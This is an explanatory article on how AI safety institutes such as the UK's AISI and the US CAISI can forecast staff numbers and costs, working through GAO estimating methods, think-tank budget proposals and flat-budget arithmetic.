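# Forecasting staff and skills for AI safety research when future projects are not yet defined

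## What is being forecast, and why it is hard

Staff forecasting for AI safety research means estimating how many people, with which skills, an organisation will need to study the risks of advanced AI systems and find ways to reduce them. It resembles other staff planning, with the added difficulty that the organisation must decide whom to hire before much of the work is defined.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, has to hire before it knows exactly what its staff will work on. It tests leading AI systems before their makers release them, briefs ministers and looks for ways to make the systems safer. In mid-2026 it had over 100 technical staff and £66m a year. That October, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised it a further £120m. The announcement gives no number of staff or years for the money. Suppose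 AISI's managers now draw up the list of posts for the financial year that begins in April 2027, because hiring takes time. They do not know which models the AI companies will hand over for testing late in that year, what those models will be able to do, or which risk will worry ministers most by then.

### The field and its employers

AI safety research covers loosely related activities. Evaluations test what an AI system can do and how it behaves, including whether it can help with something dangerous such as a cyber attack. Alignment research tries to make systems reliably act as people intend. Interpretability research tries to work out how a model reaches an answer by studying the numbers it computes along the way. Safeguards are measures to stop users from misusing a system, and security staff protect the models and the computers that run them from theft and attack. Policy researchers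 work on the related laws, standards and institutions.

AI safety research has blurry borders, and each organisation draws them differently. AISI, for example, lists control (overseeing a system that may be somewhat misaligned) separately from alignment. It also studies how AI could influence people's views and how society could become more resilient.

Most AI safety researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, government institutes such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, non-profits, or universities. The field is still small, and these employers compete for many of the same people, though each needs a somewhat different mix. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, cites an analysis of the job board run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in which nearly half of the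 posts at AI companies required information security skills. Governance jobs are often based in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship or a security clearance. The review also covers people who do no research, such as operations managers, grantmakers and those who run training programmes. A plan that counts only researchers will miss these roles, and a vacancy for head of operations can delay several research hires.

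### Headcount, FTE, scope and skill

Headcount is the number of people an organisation employs or plans to employ. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person's full working time for a year, so two half-time staff make one FTE. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international guidelines for collecting statistics on research and development, treats the two as separate measures, and they can easily differ. In an advert for a new director, the AI Security Institute said it had approximately 200 staff. Its careers page mentions secondments, consulting contracts and working patterns other than full-time, so its FTE figure is probably lower, but the headcount alone isn't enough to work out by how much.

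A project's scope is the set of questions, tasks and outputs it should cover, which is much more specific than its topic. For example, one of AISI's research questions is "How much can AI systems assist with cyber attacks?", and either two people or fifty could work on it for a year. The question becomes a scope once somebody decides which kinds of attack to test, on how many models, how often, and whether to produce a confidential note to ministers or a public tool that other laboratories can run.

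For planning purposes, a skill is the ability to do a particular kind of task to the standard the work demands. Job titles are a poor guide to skills. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many posts about hiring never specify what they mean by "research", which usually refers to technical work but sometimes includes legal and policy research. Adding up the "researchers wanted" across these posts therefore combines people who could not do each other's jobs.

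### Needed, affordable, recruitable, present

Someone who asks "how many staff will we have next year?" could be after any of four numbers.

The staff needed is the number of full-time equivalents (FTE), with the right skills, that it would take to finish the intended projects to the intended standard. This estimate is only as certain as the scope of those projects.

The number of staff a budget can fund depends on its size and on what each person costs. AISI's future annual budget is hard to work out because the Treasury's item on the new £120m doesn't give the period it covers. Spread over four years, for example, the money would add £30m a year to the £66m, a rise of a little under half. Spent in a single year, it would nearly triple the budget. Funding can also change between forecasts. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the institute would get £240m, and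 the extra £120m came sixteen months later.

Money helps to recruit staff only up to a point. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that in 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted skills it could not find across government. People with those skills normally go from application to first day in about a week, and the civil service's usual rule of fair and open competition did not suit them. The Commission, which regulates hiring into the UK civil service, let AISI make a small number of appointments by exception, within agreed limits on the type of role and the method of selection. It widened the arrangement once it was satisfied with the reporting. Security vetting also puts some candidates out of reach for some posts at any salary. According to AISI's careers page, the two lower levels of vetting usually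 require at least two years of recent UK residence and the highest usually requires ten or more, although not every role needs vetting.

The last thing to forecast is the staff who will actually be in post after late starts, resignations and transfers. AISI's website named an interim director, a chief technology officer, a chief scientist and a research director in mid-2026, and three of the four changed jobs within about half a year. UKTN (2026), a technology news site, reported in August that the interim director was returning to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced the chief technology officer's move to a new role in September. By late November, the careers page described the chief scientist as a former one. Senior people may well move more often than other staff, so this is no guide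 to turnover across the institute, but a plan that assumed all four would stay for the year would have been wrong by the autumn. Staff hired through exceptions to open competition add further departures, because the Commission allows these exceptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period.

The four numbers can be far apart. In an invented example, a team needs 12 FTE to do what its director has promised, the budget covers 10 posts, and recruiters fill 7 of them during the year. If those seven people start halfway through on average, they supply 3.5 FTE of work that year. The director can truthfully report a headcount of seven in December, even though the projects received less than a third of the effort they needed.

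Confusing how many people a team needs, can afford and can find leads to the wrong remedy. If a team is short because it cannot find senior researchers, a larger budget mostly produces more vacancies. Faster recruitment does not help a team that has already hired everyone it can pay for. The most common mistake is probably treating the number of people a team can afford as the number it needs. A budget for ten posts becomes "we need ten people", and nobody checks what work the ten were meant to do.

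### Where the uncertainty comes from

All four numbers depend on things that nobody knows at planning time. Much of the uncertainty is about which projects will exist, how large they will be and when they will start, and it helps to keep these three questions separate. How much one person will get done would be unknown even with a complete list of projects.

A minister's speech can change which projects will exist. In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) became the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the minister responsible, told the chair of the House of Commons science committee in a letter that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute published a new research agenda on 6 May 2025, and *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research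 Agenda* (2025), by the trade association techUK, summarised its priorities as priority risk areas, better evaluations, and alignment and control. By July the institute was advertising for someone to lead a workstream on criminal misuse, and UKTN (2025) reported that it had still not decided part of what that work would involve. Somebody writing the 2025 staffing plan in the autumn of 2024 would have had to guess at much of this.

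The risks also change. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited a letter in which AISI judged that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A staffing plan made at the start of that year could easily have assigned fewer people to self-improving AI than the institute would want by the end of it. Governments also respond to new risks by creating new bodies. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) go rogue. It is hard to say yet whether the unit will take work away from AISI, create more work for it or simply compete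 with it for staff.

Everyone can agree that a project will happen long before they know how large it will be. In the same week, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham offered other countries the institute's capabilities and expertise, and AI companies its support with independent evaluation of their models. The statement gives no number of countries or models. Advising two governments is a side task for a few people, but advising twenty, each with its own questions and secrecy rules, could require a department.

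Outside parties often set a project's start date. The same announcement committed AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which was then only weeks away. Nobody can recruit a standards team in that time, so such work falls to existing staff, who have to drop something else. Pre-release testing has a similar problem, because it cannot start until a company hands over a model, on a date the company chooses.

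One person's output used to be the stable part of a staffing estimate, but AI tools have made it harder to predict. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, respondents estimated how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. Their median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, looking back, and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. If these medians are right, and value is treated as output, work that occupied 20 people in March 2025 would occupy 13 a year later and about 10 the year after that. METR doubts the effect is that large. Its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they had in mind earlier findings that the gains people perceive differ from the gains measured. A planner who used the survey medians would write a quite different plan for the same projects than one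 who used the METR staff's lower answers.

These errors can cancel out. If a project turns out twice as large as planned and the people on it turn out twice as productive, it needs exactly the forecast number of staff. The forecast then appears correct, so the next one will probably repeat both mistakes.

### Why an ordinary workforce plan fits badly

Most workforce planning assumes that next year's tasks will be much like this year's and that people will do them at about the same rate. If a hospital laboratory ran 100,000 blood tests last year with ten technicians and expects to run 110,000 next year, it needs about eleven technicians. The calculation is easy because a blood test is the same job every time and the laboratory has years of records.

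Research fails the first assumption almost by definition. The OECD counts an activity as research and development only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. By that standard, a task that staff have done many times, at a known rate and with a predictable result, has mostly stopped being research. An ordinary plan works reasonably well for the parts of an institute's work that do repeat, such as payroll, contracts, and running established tests on each new model with existing software (AISI has built and released its own, called Inspect). It doesn't help decide how many people should look for safety techniques that will hold for much more capable systems, because AISI warned in its letter to the prime minister that there is no reliable evidence that current techniques will.

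The second assumption depends on a past rate of output, which becomes outdated quickly where AI tools do part of the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examined contributions to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On a small but growing share of the days that contributors worked, one person produced work that an experienced developer without AI would need more than 24 hours to reproduce. Three AI models estimated those hours, and engineers working on an AI company's own coding tool are hardly typical, so the finding indicates the direction of change more than a rate to use in planning.

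The rate has proved difficult to measure directly. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI tools cut the time open-source developers took on tasks by 18% for those who had also taken part in its earlier study, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, and the interval also included zero. On the first group's figures, a job that takes ten weeks without AI could take anywhere from a little over six weeks to nearly eleven with it. METR thinks its estimates may understate the gain, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI may have dropped out of the experiment, and it is redesigning the study.

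There is also very little history to plan from. AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and has since changed its name, focus, budget and much of its leadership, so any attrition or hiring rates it has recorded are a weak guide to its future. Figures from elsewhere are not much help either. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that many of the available sources on hiring in the field were outdated or unreliable, and that the fullest public account of what governance teams wanted was a post from 2023. A manager using that account to plan policy roles for 2027 would be relying on information four years old.

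## Counting staff from the work to be done

An organisation without a useful hiring history can start from its instructions. A bottom-up estimate lists the tasks the organisation has taken on, assigns a number of people to each, and adds them up. Its main advantage is that critics can dispute individual lines. A finance minister who hears "we need 150 people" can only accept or reject the total. If the request includes a line for four people to test whether new models can help with cyber attacks, the minister can ask someone who has run such tests whether four is about right.

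### From a list of tasks to a number of people

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, publishes a standard reference on such estimates, GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020). GAO had ships and IT systems in mind, but the steps carry over to a research institute fairly easily:

1. Write down every task that a law, a minister, a board or a funder has told the organisation to do.
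2. Split each task into work packages, which are pieces of work with a definite output that a small group can be responsible for.
3. Estimate the person-years each package needs, a person-year being the work one FTE does in a year.
4. Add support staff, usually by means of a support ratio, because somebody has to lead, recruit and run the payroll.
5. Add the costs that aren't staff, such as computing power, contractors and grants.

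Suppose a government has told a new team to find out whether AI models help people carry out cyber attacks. Nobody can estimate the staff needed for this task until it is split into smaller packages. The team's leader guesses that building the test tasks will take 3 person-years, running them on each new model 2, reading the transcripts to check whether the scores are misleading 1.5, and briefing officials 1, for a total of 7.5. With one support person for every eight technical staff, the team needs about 8.4 FTE.

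The second step requires the most skill. GAO's *Cost Estimating Best Practices and the Estimating Process* recommends breaking the work down in enough detail that nothing is missing or counted twice. The invented team could easily count transcript reading twice if the person who estimated the work for "running the tests" assumed it included looking at the results.

### Sizing one package

Analogy is the quickest method when a similar team exists. The estimator takes what that team needed and adjusts for the differences. GAO's *Cost Estimating Methods* gives the example of a jet engine that cost $5.2M and produces 12,000 pounds of thrust. If cost rises in proportion to thrust, a 16,000-pound engine should cost $6.9M, but GAO adds that the estimator needs a good engineering reason to assume that proportion. Similarly, a team that wants to cover twice as many kinds of cyber attack as its neighbour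 probably doesn't need twice the people, because all the tests can run on the same software, but the estimator can only guess how many fewer it needs. An analogy also relies on a single data point.

Where records cover many cases, an estimator can fit a formula. In GAO's example, fitting out a site costs $82,800 plus $26,500 for each workstation, based on 11 past cases with between 7 and 47 workstations. A testing team with good records might find that it needs one person-year to maintain its software plus a tenth of a person-year for each model, so 20 models a year would take three people. Such formulas are unreliable outside the range of the records. GAO's formula gives a cost of $82,800 for a site with no workstations, and a team that has only tested 8 to 20 models a year should be wary of using its formula for 60.

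Safety teams rarely have such records, so they mostly ask people who have done something similar. GAO advises organisations to use expert opinion sparingly and does not consider it very accurate as a main method. It suggests asking what data lies behind each opinion and warns that one expert may dominate the discussion. GAO's *Collecting Risk and Uncertainty Data* also advises against interviewing staff with an authority figure in the room, because people hesitate to describe a bad outcome when they fear a penalty for it. For example, a junior engineer may not say in front of the director that the last set of tests took twice as long as the director remembers.

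A single number from an expert hides how unsure the expert is. A better question is what the package would take if it went well, what it would most likely take, and what it would take if it went badly. For the invented team, the answers in person-years might be:

| Work package | Low | Most likely | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the test tasks | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Run them on each new model | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
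| Read transcripts and check scores | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Brief officials | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13 | 8.3 |

The average here is the sum of the three answers divided by three. This is the mean of a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises in a straight line from the low figure to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the high one. For most packages the average is above the most likely figure, because work can overrun by more than it can finish early. In the unmanned aircraft example in GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, the low figure for software is 9% below the most likely one and the high figure is 48% above.

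Adding up the most likely figures therefore gives a total that will probably be too small. *How To Make Your Cost Estimate* (Book, 2004) puts such totals typically between the 20th and 30th percentiles of the possible costs, which means a 70% to 80% chance of needing more. The invented team does slightly worse than that. If its four packages vary independently, the 7.5 person-years its leader asked for will be enough only about one time in five. To be enough four times in five, the figure has to be about 9, or about 10 if the packages tend to overrun together, perhaps because new models turn out to be awkward to test in general.

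Even the high figure is usually too low. GAO cites studies in which experts identified at best 70% of the possible range, and it suggests treating their low and high answers as the 15th and 85th percentiles. For the first package, this widens a range of 2 to 5 person-years to roughly 0.4 to 7. That is a wide range for a small package, but it is reasonable given how little anybody knows about building a kind of test that doesn't exist yet.

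### An estimate for CAISI

The most detailed example for an AI safety body is probably the think tank Institute for Progress's (IFP) 2026 estimate for CAISI, the US counterpart of AISI. IFP took its task list from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the Commerce Secretary's announcement about CAISI. It grouped the tasks into four workstreams and estimated the people, computing power and programmes they would need. To do this, it talked to members of leading AI evaluation organisations and compared its figures with staffing at institutions such as AISI.

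IFP costed two versions of the centre when, by its estimate, CAISI's actual funding was about $15M a year. A "limited" CAISI, at $26M a year, would run basic evaluations on new American and foreign models, write baseline standards and have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. An "equipped" CAISI, at $84M, would carry out every task on the list. It would run more tests more often, work with DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and help to set up a centre through which banks and utilities could warn each other of AI-enabled attacks. The two figures are for different amounts of work, not the low and high ends of one estimate, and IFP's published text gives no range around either.

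IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for everybody, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover what an employee costs beyond salary, which comes to about $350,000 a person. At that rate, the budgets for the four workstreams in the equipped version cover roughly 10 people to bring AI expertise into government ($3.5M), 70 to develop evaluations and standards ($24.6M), 39 to monitor the field and run the evaluations ($13.7M), and 29 to share findings and work with industry and other countries ($10.2M).

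IFP then adds one support person, counting leadership and operations, for every 6 to 10 technical staff, which it considers in line with AISI and METR. It adds 10% for other overheads, and on the resulting sum a further 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing power. Anyone can redo the addition, on the assumption that the workstream figures are staff costs only:

| Step | With a 10:1 support ratio | With a 6:1 support ratio |
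|---|---|---|
| Four workstreams (about 149 people) | $52.0M | $52.0M |
| Support staff (15 or 25 people) | $5.2M | $8.7M |
| Other overheads, 10% | $5.7M | $6.1M |
| Contracts and grants, 10% | $6.3M | $6.7M |
| Computing power, 8% | $5.0M | $5.3M |
| Total | about $74M | about $79M |

That leaves $5M to $10M of the $84M unexplained in the published text. IFP links to a public spreadsheet that gives each cost and the method behind it, which is the place to start for anyone using the $84M figure. If the workstream figures already include some computing or contracting, the gap is larger. A support ratio of about 4:1 would close it, but that is outside IFP's range.

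To estimate the cost per person, IFP multiplies salary by 1.8. It took this multiplier from NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, where internal running costs are 1.78 times salaries. The multiplier presumably already includes offices and administration, so the extra 10% IFP adds for other overheads may count some of them twice. Removing that 10% lowers the total by about $7M. IFP acknowledges that using a flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. These errors partly offset each other in the total, but they would matter a good deal to anyone using the figures to decide which posts to advertise.

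The number of technical staff affects the total more than any of these other figures. With an 8:1 support ratio and the three allowances, each additional technical person adds about $510,000. If developing evaluations took 105 people instead of 70, the budget would rise by about $18M, roughly as much as all three allowances combined. The salary and the multiplier come from published federal figures, but the estimate of 70 comes from interviews and comparisons.

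### CAISI+

Another think tank, the Federation of American Scientists, had costed a larger version of the same institute in 2025. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes a centre called "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff, which would cost $155M to $275M to set up and $67M to $155M a year to run. Of the staff, 40% to 60% would work in technical research, 25% to 35% in security operations (including attacking models to find their weaknesses), 10% to 15% in policy and strategy, and 15% to 20% in support.

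These percentages help a reader picture the organisation, but their midpoints add up to 110%, so a planner can't use the middle of every range. If "technical staff" means research and security operations together, those two must make up 65% to 75% of the centre to leave room for the other functions, and the whole centre would employ about 105 to 230 people.

The budgets show that the two proposals describe different institutions, although IFP's 149 people are at the top of the Federation's range. IFP's $84M is about $560,000 for each person in the workstreams. The Federation's figures come to between $840,000 and $1M for each technical employee, if the low budget goes with the low staff number and the high with the high. Much of the difference is probably security. CAISI+ would host companies' models on its own computers, in a facility able to withstand attacks by hostile states, whereas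 IFP's formula includes about $5M a year for computing and nothing for a building. Two estimates that both start from the work can differ by tens of millions of dollars because one includes a task that the other leaves out.

They also differ on support staff. The Federation's 15% to 20% means one support person for every four to six others, while IFP has one for every six to ten, even though IFP counts leadership as support and the Federation puts it under policy. Applying the Federation's 20% to IFP's workstreams brings the total to $84M. This is probably a coincidence, but it shows how much a ratio that few people would question can change a budget.

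### Open research

The method works well when a package has a clear end. If 20 models arrive in a year and each needs 30 person-days across all the tests, the work takes 600 days, which is a little under three people at 220 working days each. If twice as many models arrive, the team needs about twice as many people. This calculation can't be done for "find a reliable way to detect backdoors". A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has secretly planted in a model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Nobody knows how many person-years it would take to build a reliable detector, or whether anyone can build one.

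IFP runs into this in its largest workstream. Building evaluations for backdoors, and for whether a model holds up against deliberate attack, is still an open research problem, and IFP remarks that "staff could scale much further before hitting diminishing returns". It kept its numbers conservative because people outside government can do much of the work. That reason is sensible, but it concerns who should do the research. The staff number for backdoor evaluations therefore reflects a decision about how much of an open problem the US government should take on. IFP adds these staff to the staff for jobs that somebody could time, so a reader who sees only the total can't separate the two.

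The same reasoning could justify a much larger staff or a smaller one. Nothing in IFP's argument would rule out 35 more people if Congress wanted them, and if universities took over the work of 20 of the 70, the budget would fall by about $10M. The $84M is not the cost of finishing the Action Plan's tasks, because several of them have no end point.

GAO has met a version of this problem in weapons programmes that depended on technology nobody had yet built. Its *Assumptions, Sensitivity, and Risk Analysis* reports that assumptions about how mature a technology is tend to be optimistic, and that programmes relying on mature technology were better placed to succeed. For the bottom-up method, it also calls for a product specification that is "well known and stable". Research into how to make future AI systems safe meets neither condition. *Guidance for AI Software Development* (Minkiewicz, 2025)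 argues that traditional methods of estimating software costs fall short even for ordinary AI projects, whose development is iterative and experimental.

Some parts of an open problem have a clear end and can be estimated. For example, an engineer who has done similar work could estimate the staff needed to plant known backdoors in a few small models and check whether existing detection methods find them, or to write the software that runs the checks. These estimates give a minimum for the project. The rest of the project is finding an idea that works. That is better entered as an allocation, such as "four people for a year, then a review", on a separate list from the estimated tasks.

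### Forgotten tasks and optimistic durations

According to GAO, a strength of bottom-up estimates is that the estimator can see exactly what they include and whether anything is missing, and a weakness is that elements can be left out by accident. Both are true because an omission from a list is visible only to someone who already knows that the missing task exists.

Comparing lists is an easy way to find gaps. Emergency assessments for the president are one of the three core functions of CAISI+. IFP has no separate workstream for emergencies, although it describes the White House hastily setting up a task force after two new models showed a jump in their ability to carry out cyber attacks. A similar event in 2027 would pull people off their planned work. Contracting also creates work. If the centre spends $6M or $7M a year on outside experts, somebody has to write the specifications, choose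 the contractors and check what they deliver, and that person may well be a researcher who is already fully booked.

Estimators also miss tasks within a package when they picture only its most obvious part. Running an evaluation, for example, involves more than starting the test, as IFP explains. A model's score depends increasingly on the software and instructions around it, so evaluators have to experiment to find the set-up that brings out its best performance. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. An estimator who has never run an evaluation could easily leave out the reading.

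Optimism about durations is harder to spot, because each line of the estimate looks plausible. GAO's *Cost Estimating Challenges* traces many bad estimates to such optimism. In its example, a team plans to write 100,000 lines of code and ends up writing 200,000, or expects to reuse 80,000 lines from an old system and manages 10,000. GAO also found that officials in five of six space programmes had assumed that critical technologies would be ready in time. For one satellite system, only one of 14 critical technologies was mature when the programme began, and large cost increases and delays followed. A safety team that plans to adapt last year's tests for this year's models is making much the same assumption about reuse.

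IFP makes an assumption of this sort in its estimate. It expects that the evaluation suites, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", so CAISI could hire many engineers at the start and later move them to other work. Tests of what AI can do seem unlikely to last that long. IFP itself complains that the administration's 2027 budget request is too small because it predates the latest two models, and if a few months of progress can make a budget outdated, it can probably do the same to a test. Some suites may last, perhaps those that check whether a model repeats a foreign government's propaganda. If the others need rebuilding every year or two, most of the 70 people will have to keep working on them, and CAISI will have to hire more staff for the work IFP expected them to move on to.

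Planners usually protect against all this by adding a percentage to the estimate. That is better than nothing, but a round percentage can be as arbitrary as the estimate itself. For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau added 10% to its costs for three years, or $829M, and GAO found that officials could not justify the figure. IFP gives no basis in its published text for the 10%, 10% and 8% it added.

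### Estimators with an interest in the total

The people who estimate what an institute needs often have a stake in the answer. GAO's *The Need for Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* describes managers who deliberately lower an estimate or shorten a schedule to make a programme more appealing. A think tank that wants a bigger institute may be tempted to estimate too high or too low. IFP hopes that a request for about $84M "would anchor congressional negotiations", which favours a high number. It also notes that this is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet, a comparison that works only while the number stays modest. The Federation's memo came out of a fellowship that helps people put their policy ideas into practice.

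Both organisations are open about what they want, and having an interest in the result doesn't necessarily make their counts wrong. A bigger problem is that the method has no step for dropping a task. IFP estimates the cost of everything the Action Plan sets out for CAISI, but a bottom-up estimate doesn't test whether each task is worth its cost. Someone with no stake in the institute might well cut the hackathons before debating the support ratio.

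Ranges help with part of this, because a range is harder to present as a settled need. Book advised giving decision-makers the probability of success at each level of funding, so that a budget at the 80th percentile has a 20% chance of overrunning. A legislator could do more with "$84M would probably be enough, $95M almost certainly" than with $84M alone. Politicians do notice the uncertainty. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the congressman behind a bill on CAISI withdrew his own $100M amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

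IFP relied most on comparison with a similar body as a check. Its equipped CAISI comes to between 164 and 174 people with support staff, not far below AISI's roughly 200. This is less reassuring than it looks, because IFP had already used AISI as a model for its support ratios, and AISI's size reflects what British ministers agreed to pay for as well as what the work required. The result also depends heavily on which body is chosen for comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda at the Department of Commerce*, a proposal for a separate research centre, uses the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded laboratory with roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130M. That is about $186,000 a person, against roughly $500,000 in IFP's model. At the laboratory's cost per person, $84M would pay for some 450 people.

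IFP's "limited" centre may be no larger than the existing CAISI, though it would cost much more. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's staff in July 2026 at more than three times CAISI's, which would mean CAISI had fewer than about 70 people. On the arithmetic above, IFP's limited version pays for about 57. Perhaps CAISI's current staff cost much less than $350,000 each, or other agencies pay for some of them. Anyone using IFP's price to plan posts should first find out what explains the difference.

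GAO's strongest recommendation is a second estimate by people outside the organisation. In 2004, the office running a military satellite programme estimated that it would cost about $6 billion, assuming the new satellites would have ten times the capacity of the old ones at half the cost and weight. An independent group looked at the weights of past satellites, concluded that the technology could not achieve this, and estimated $8.7 billion. Nosbisch (2025), in *Implementing GAO Best Practices*, adds that independent estimates get better the further the estimators are from the project office. That distance is hard to achieve in AI safety, because most people who know how long it takes to build a backdoor test are employed by organisations that would gain from a larger budget or compete for the same staff. Professional cost estimators who know nothing about backdoors could still question the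 ratios, the percentages and the missing ranges.

The Federation proposes that GAO review CAISI+ after three years, alongside a scientific study by the National Academies. That would be too late to correct the first estimate, but the next one could start from what the work actually took. An institute can start keeping that record itself in the first year. If the invented team records that reading transcripts took 3 person-years instead of the planned 1.5, it can use the measured figure in its next estimate instead of a guess.

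## Counting staff from a budget, and what that leaves out

An organisation can also start from the money. A budget-based estimate takes the sum available, subtracts what the organisation will spend on things other than staff, and divides the rest by the cost of a person:

headcount = (budget − non-staff costs) ÷ fully loaded cost per person

The fully loaded cost of a staff member is their yearly salary plus the yearly cost of their benefits, offices and administration. The division is simple, and most of the errors come from the two cost figures.

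### What $15M pays for

CAISI had roughly $15M for the 2026 financial year, which would pay for about 43 people at IFP's fully loaded cost of about $350,000 a person, if CAISI bought nothing else.

IFP's allowances for overheads, contracts, grants and computing power add about 30 cents to each dollar of staff cost. A $15M budget therefore covers $11.6M of staff costs, enough for 33 people.

IFP's 8% for computing power comes to about $1M. That might be enough for a centre that mostly runs tests on finished models, but a team that trains its own models for experiments could easily spend several times as much. If computing power took 30% instead, a figure assumed here to show the effect, the number of people would fall to 28.

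The headcount also depends on whether an allowance is a percentage of staff costs or of the whole budget. IFP's allowances are percentages added to staff costs. If a director instead says that 30% of the whole budget goes on computing power, the bill is $4.5M rather than $3.2M, and the rest pays for 25 people.

| What the $15M has to cover | People |
|---|---|
| Staff only | 43 |
| Staff, plus 18% for contracts, grants and computing power | 36 |
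| The same, with 10% for other overheads added first | 33 |
| The same, with computing power at 30% instead of 8% | 28 |
| The same, with computing power at 30% of the whole budget | 25 |

The row with 36 people leaves out the 10% for overheads that IFP may have counted twice.

Part of the $15M is also temporary. Congress appropriated up to $10M for the year, and the other $5M is half of a $10M loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which IFP spreads over two years. Without the loan, the same calculation gives 22 people. If CAISI had hired 33 permanent staff based on the $15M, it would need new money for a third of them when the loan ran out, and more if it had to repay the loan from its own budget.

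### The UK settlement for AISI

AISI has known its funding much further ahead than CAISI has. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose *Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (DSIT, 2025) allocated it £66M for 2025/26 and £60M for each of the next four years. According to a footnote, the money is "to maintain current operations". The allocations for those four years add up to the £240M that Civil Service World had reported in June 2025.

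A flat budget pays for fewer people every year if the cost of a person rises. Suppose it rises by 4% a year, and other costs keep their share of the budget:

| Financial year | Budget | Staff it pays for (2025/26 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66M | 100 |
| 2026/27 | £60M | 87 |
| 2027/28 | £60M | 84 |
| 2028/29 | £60M | 81 |
| 2029/30 | £60M | 78 |

The last year's budget covers about 11% fewer people than the 2026/27 budget, and 22% fewer than the 2025/26 budget. The fall over the four flat years would be about 6% with increases of 2% a year, and 16% with increases of 6%. To maintain its operations on this budget, AISI would probably need cheaper staff, more output from each of them, or less spending on everything else. DSIT gives no reason for the drop from £66M to £60M. If the higher figure included one-off purchases, AISI could have absorbed the drop without losing anyone.

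This assumes that the £60M is in cash, meaning it isn't adjusted for inflation. DSIT doesn't say so, but the Treasury normally sets departmental budgets in cash, and official documents tend to flag the exceptions. The 2025 Spending Review, for example, gives the increase in the health department's capital budgets as £4 billion in cash and £2.3 billion in real terms, or after inflation. If AISI's £60M were in real terms, its staffing would shrink only to the extent that researchers' pay rose faster than prices. With pay rising by 4% and prices by 2%, AISI would lose about 6% of its staffing by the last year instead of 11%.

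DSIT also doesn't say what the £60M covers. AISI gives grants to outside researchers and uses a lot of computing power, and either could be paid for from this money or from another budget. Some of its staff costs may also be in another budget. The *Main Estimate memorandum 2026 to 2027* (DSIT, 2026), which explains the department's spending to Parliament, counts R&D as capital spending and puts £369M of core administration costs in a separate budget for day-to-day spending. If that administration money pays for AISI's building, lawyers and recruiters, each person costs more than AISI's own budget suggests.

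The boundary between the two budgets also changes. In 2026/27 DSIT transferred the UK Space Agency's corporate staff costs from capital to administration and switched £21.5M for cloud computing from capital to day-to-day spending. A similar change at AISI would alter its budget line even if the same people kept doing the same work. Anyone comparing a budget across years should check for such changes before concluding that a team has grown or shrunk.

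Because of these gaps, the budget gives only a rough cost per person. Dividing the £60M for 2026/27 by AISI's roughly 200 staff gives £300,000 each. If grants and computing power take a third of the money, which is a guess, the cost per person falls to £200,000.

The difference matters because AISI now has more money to spend. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an extra £120M, which superseded the flat plan after a year. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, connects the announcement to security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It also notes that two days earlier governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. If AISI receives the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget rises by £40M to £100M. The increase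 would pay for about 130 more people at £300,000 each, or 200 at £200,000.

Both figures assume that the next hire will cost as much as the average staff member. The next hire could cost less, because AISI already has its testing software and managers, or more, if the remaining candidates have turned down the current salaries. A finance team that records the cost of recent hires separately can use that figure instead of the average.

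### Costs missing from the division

Budgeting computing power as a percentage assumes that the bill grows with the number of staff. The bill for testing models depends much more on how many models there are and how often the team tests them. Suppose a centre tests 20 models a year at $100,000 each, so computing power costs $2M whatever the centre's size. With IFP's other allowances, a budget of $15M pays for 31 people and a budget of $10M pays for 19. Cutting the budget by a third reduces staff by nearly 40%, because the computing bill stays the same.

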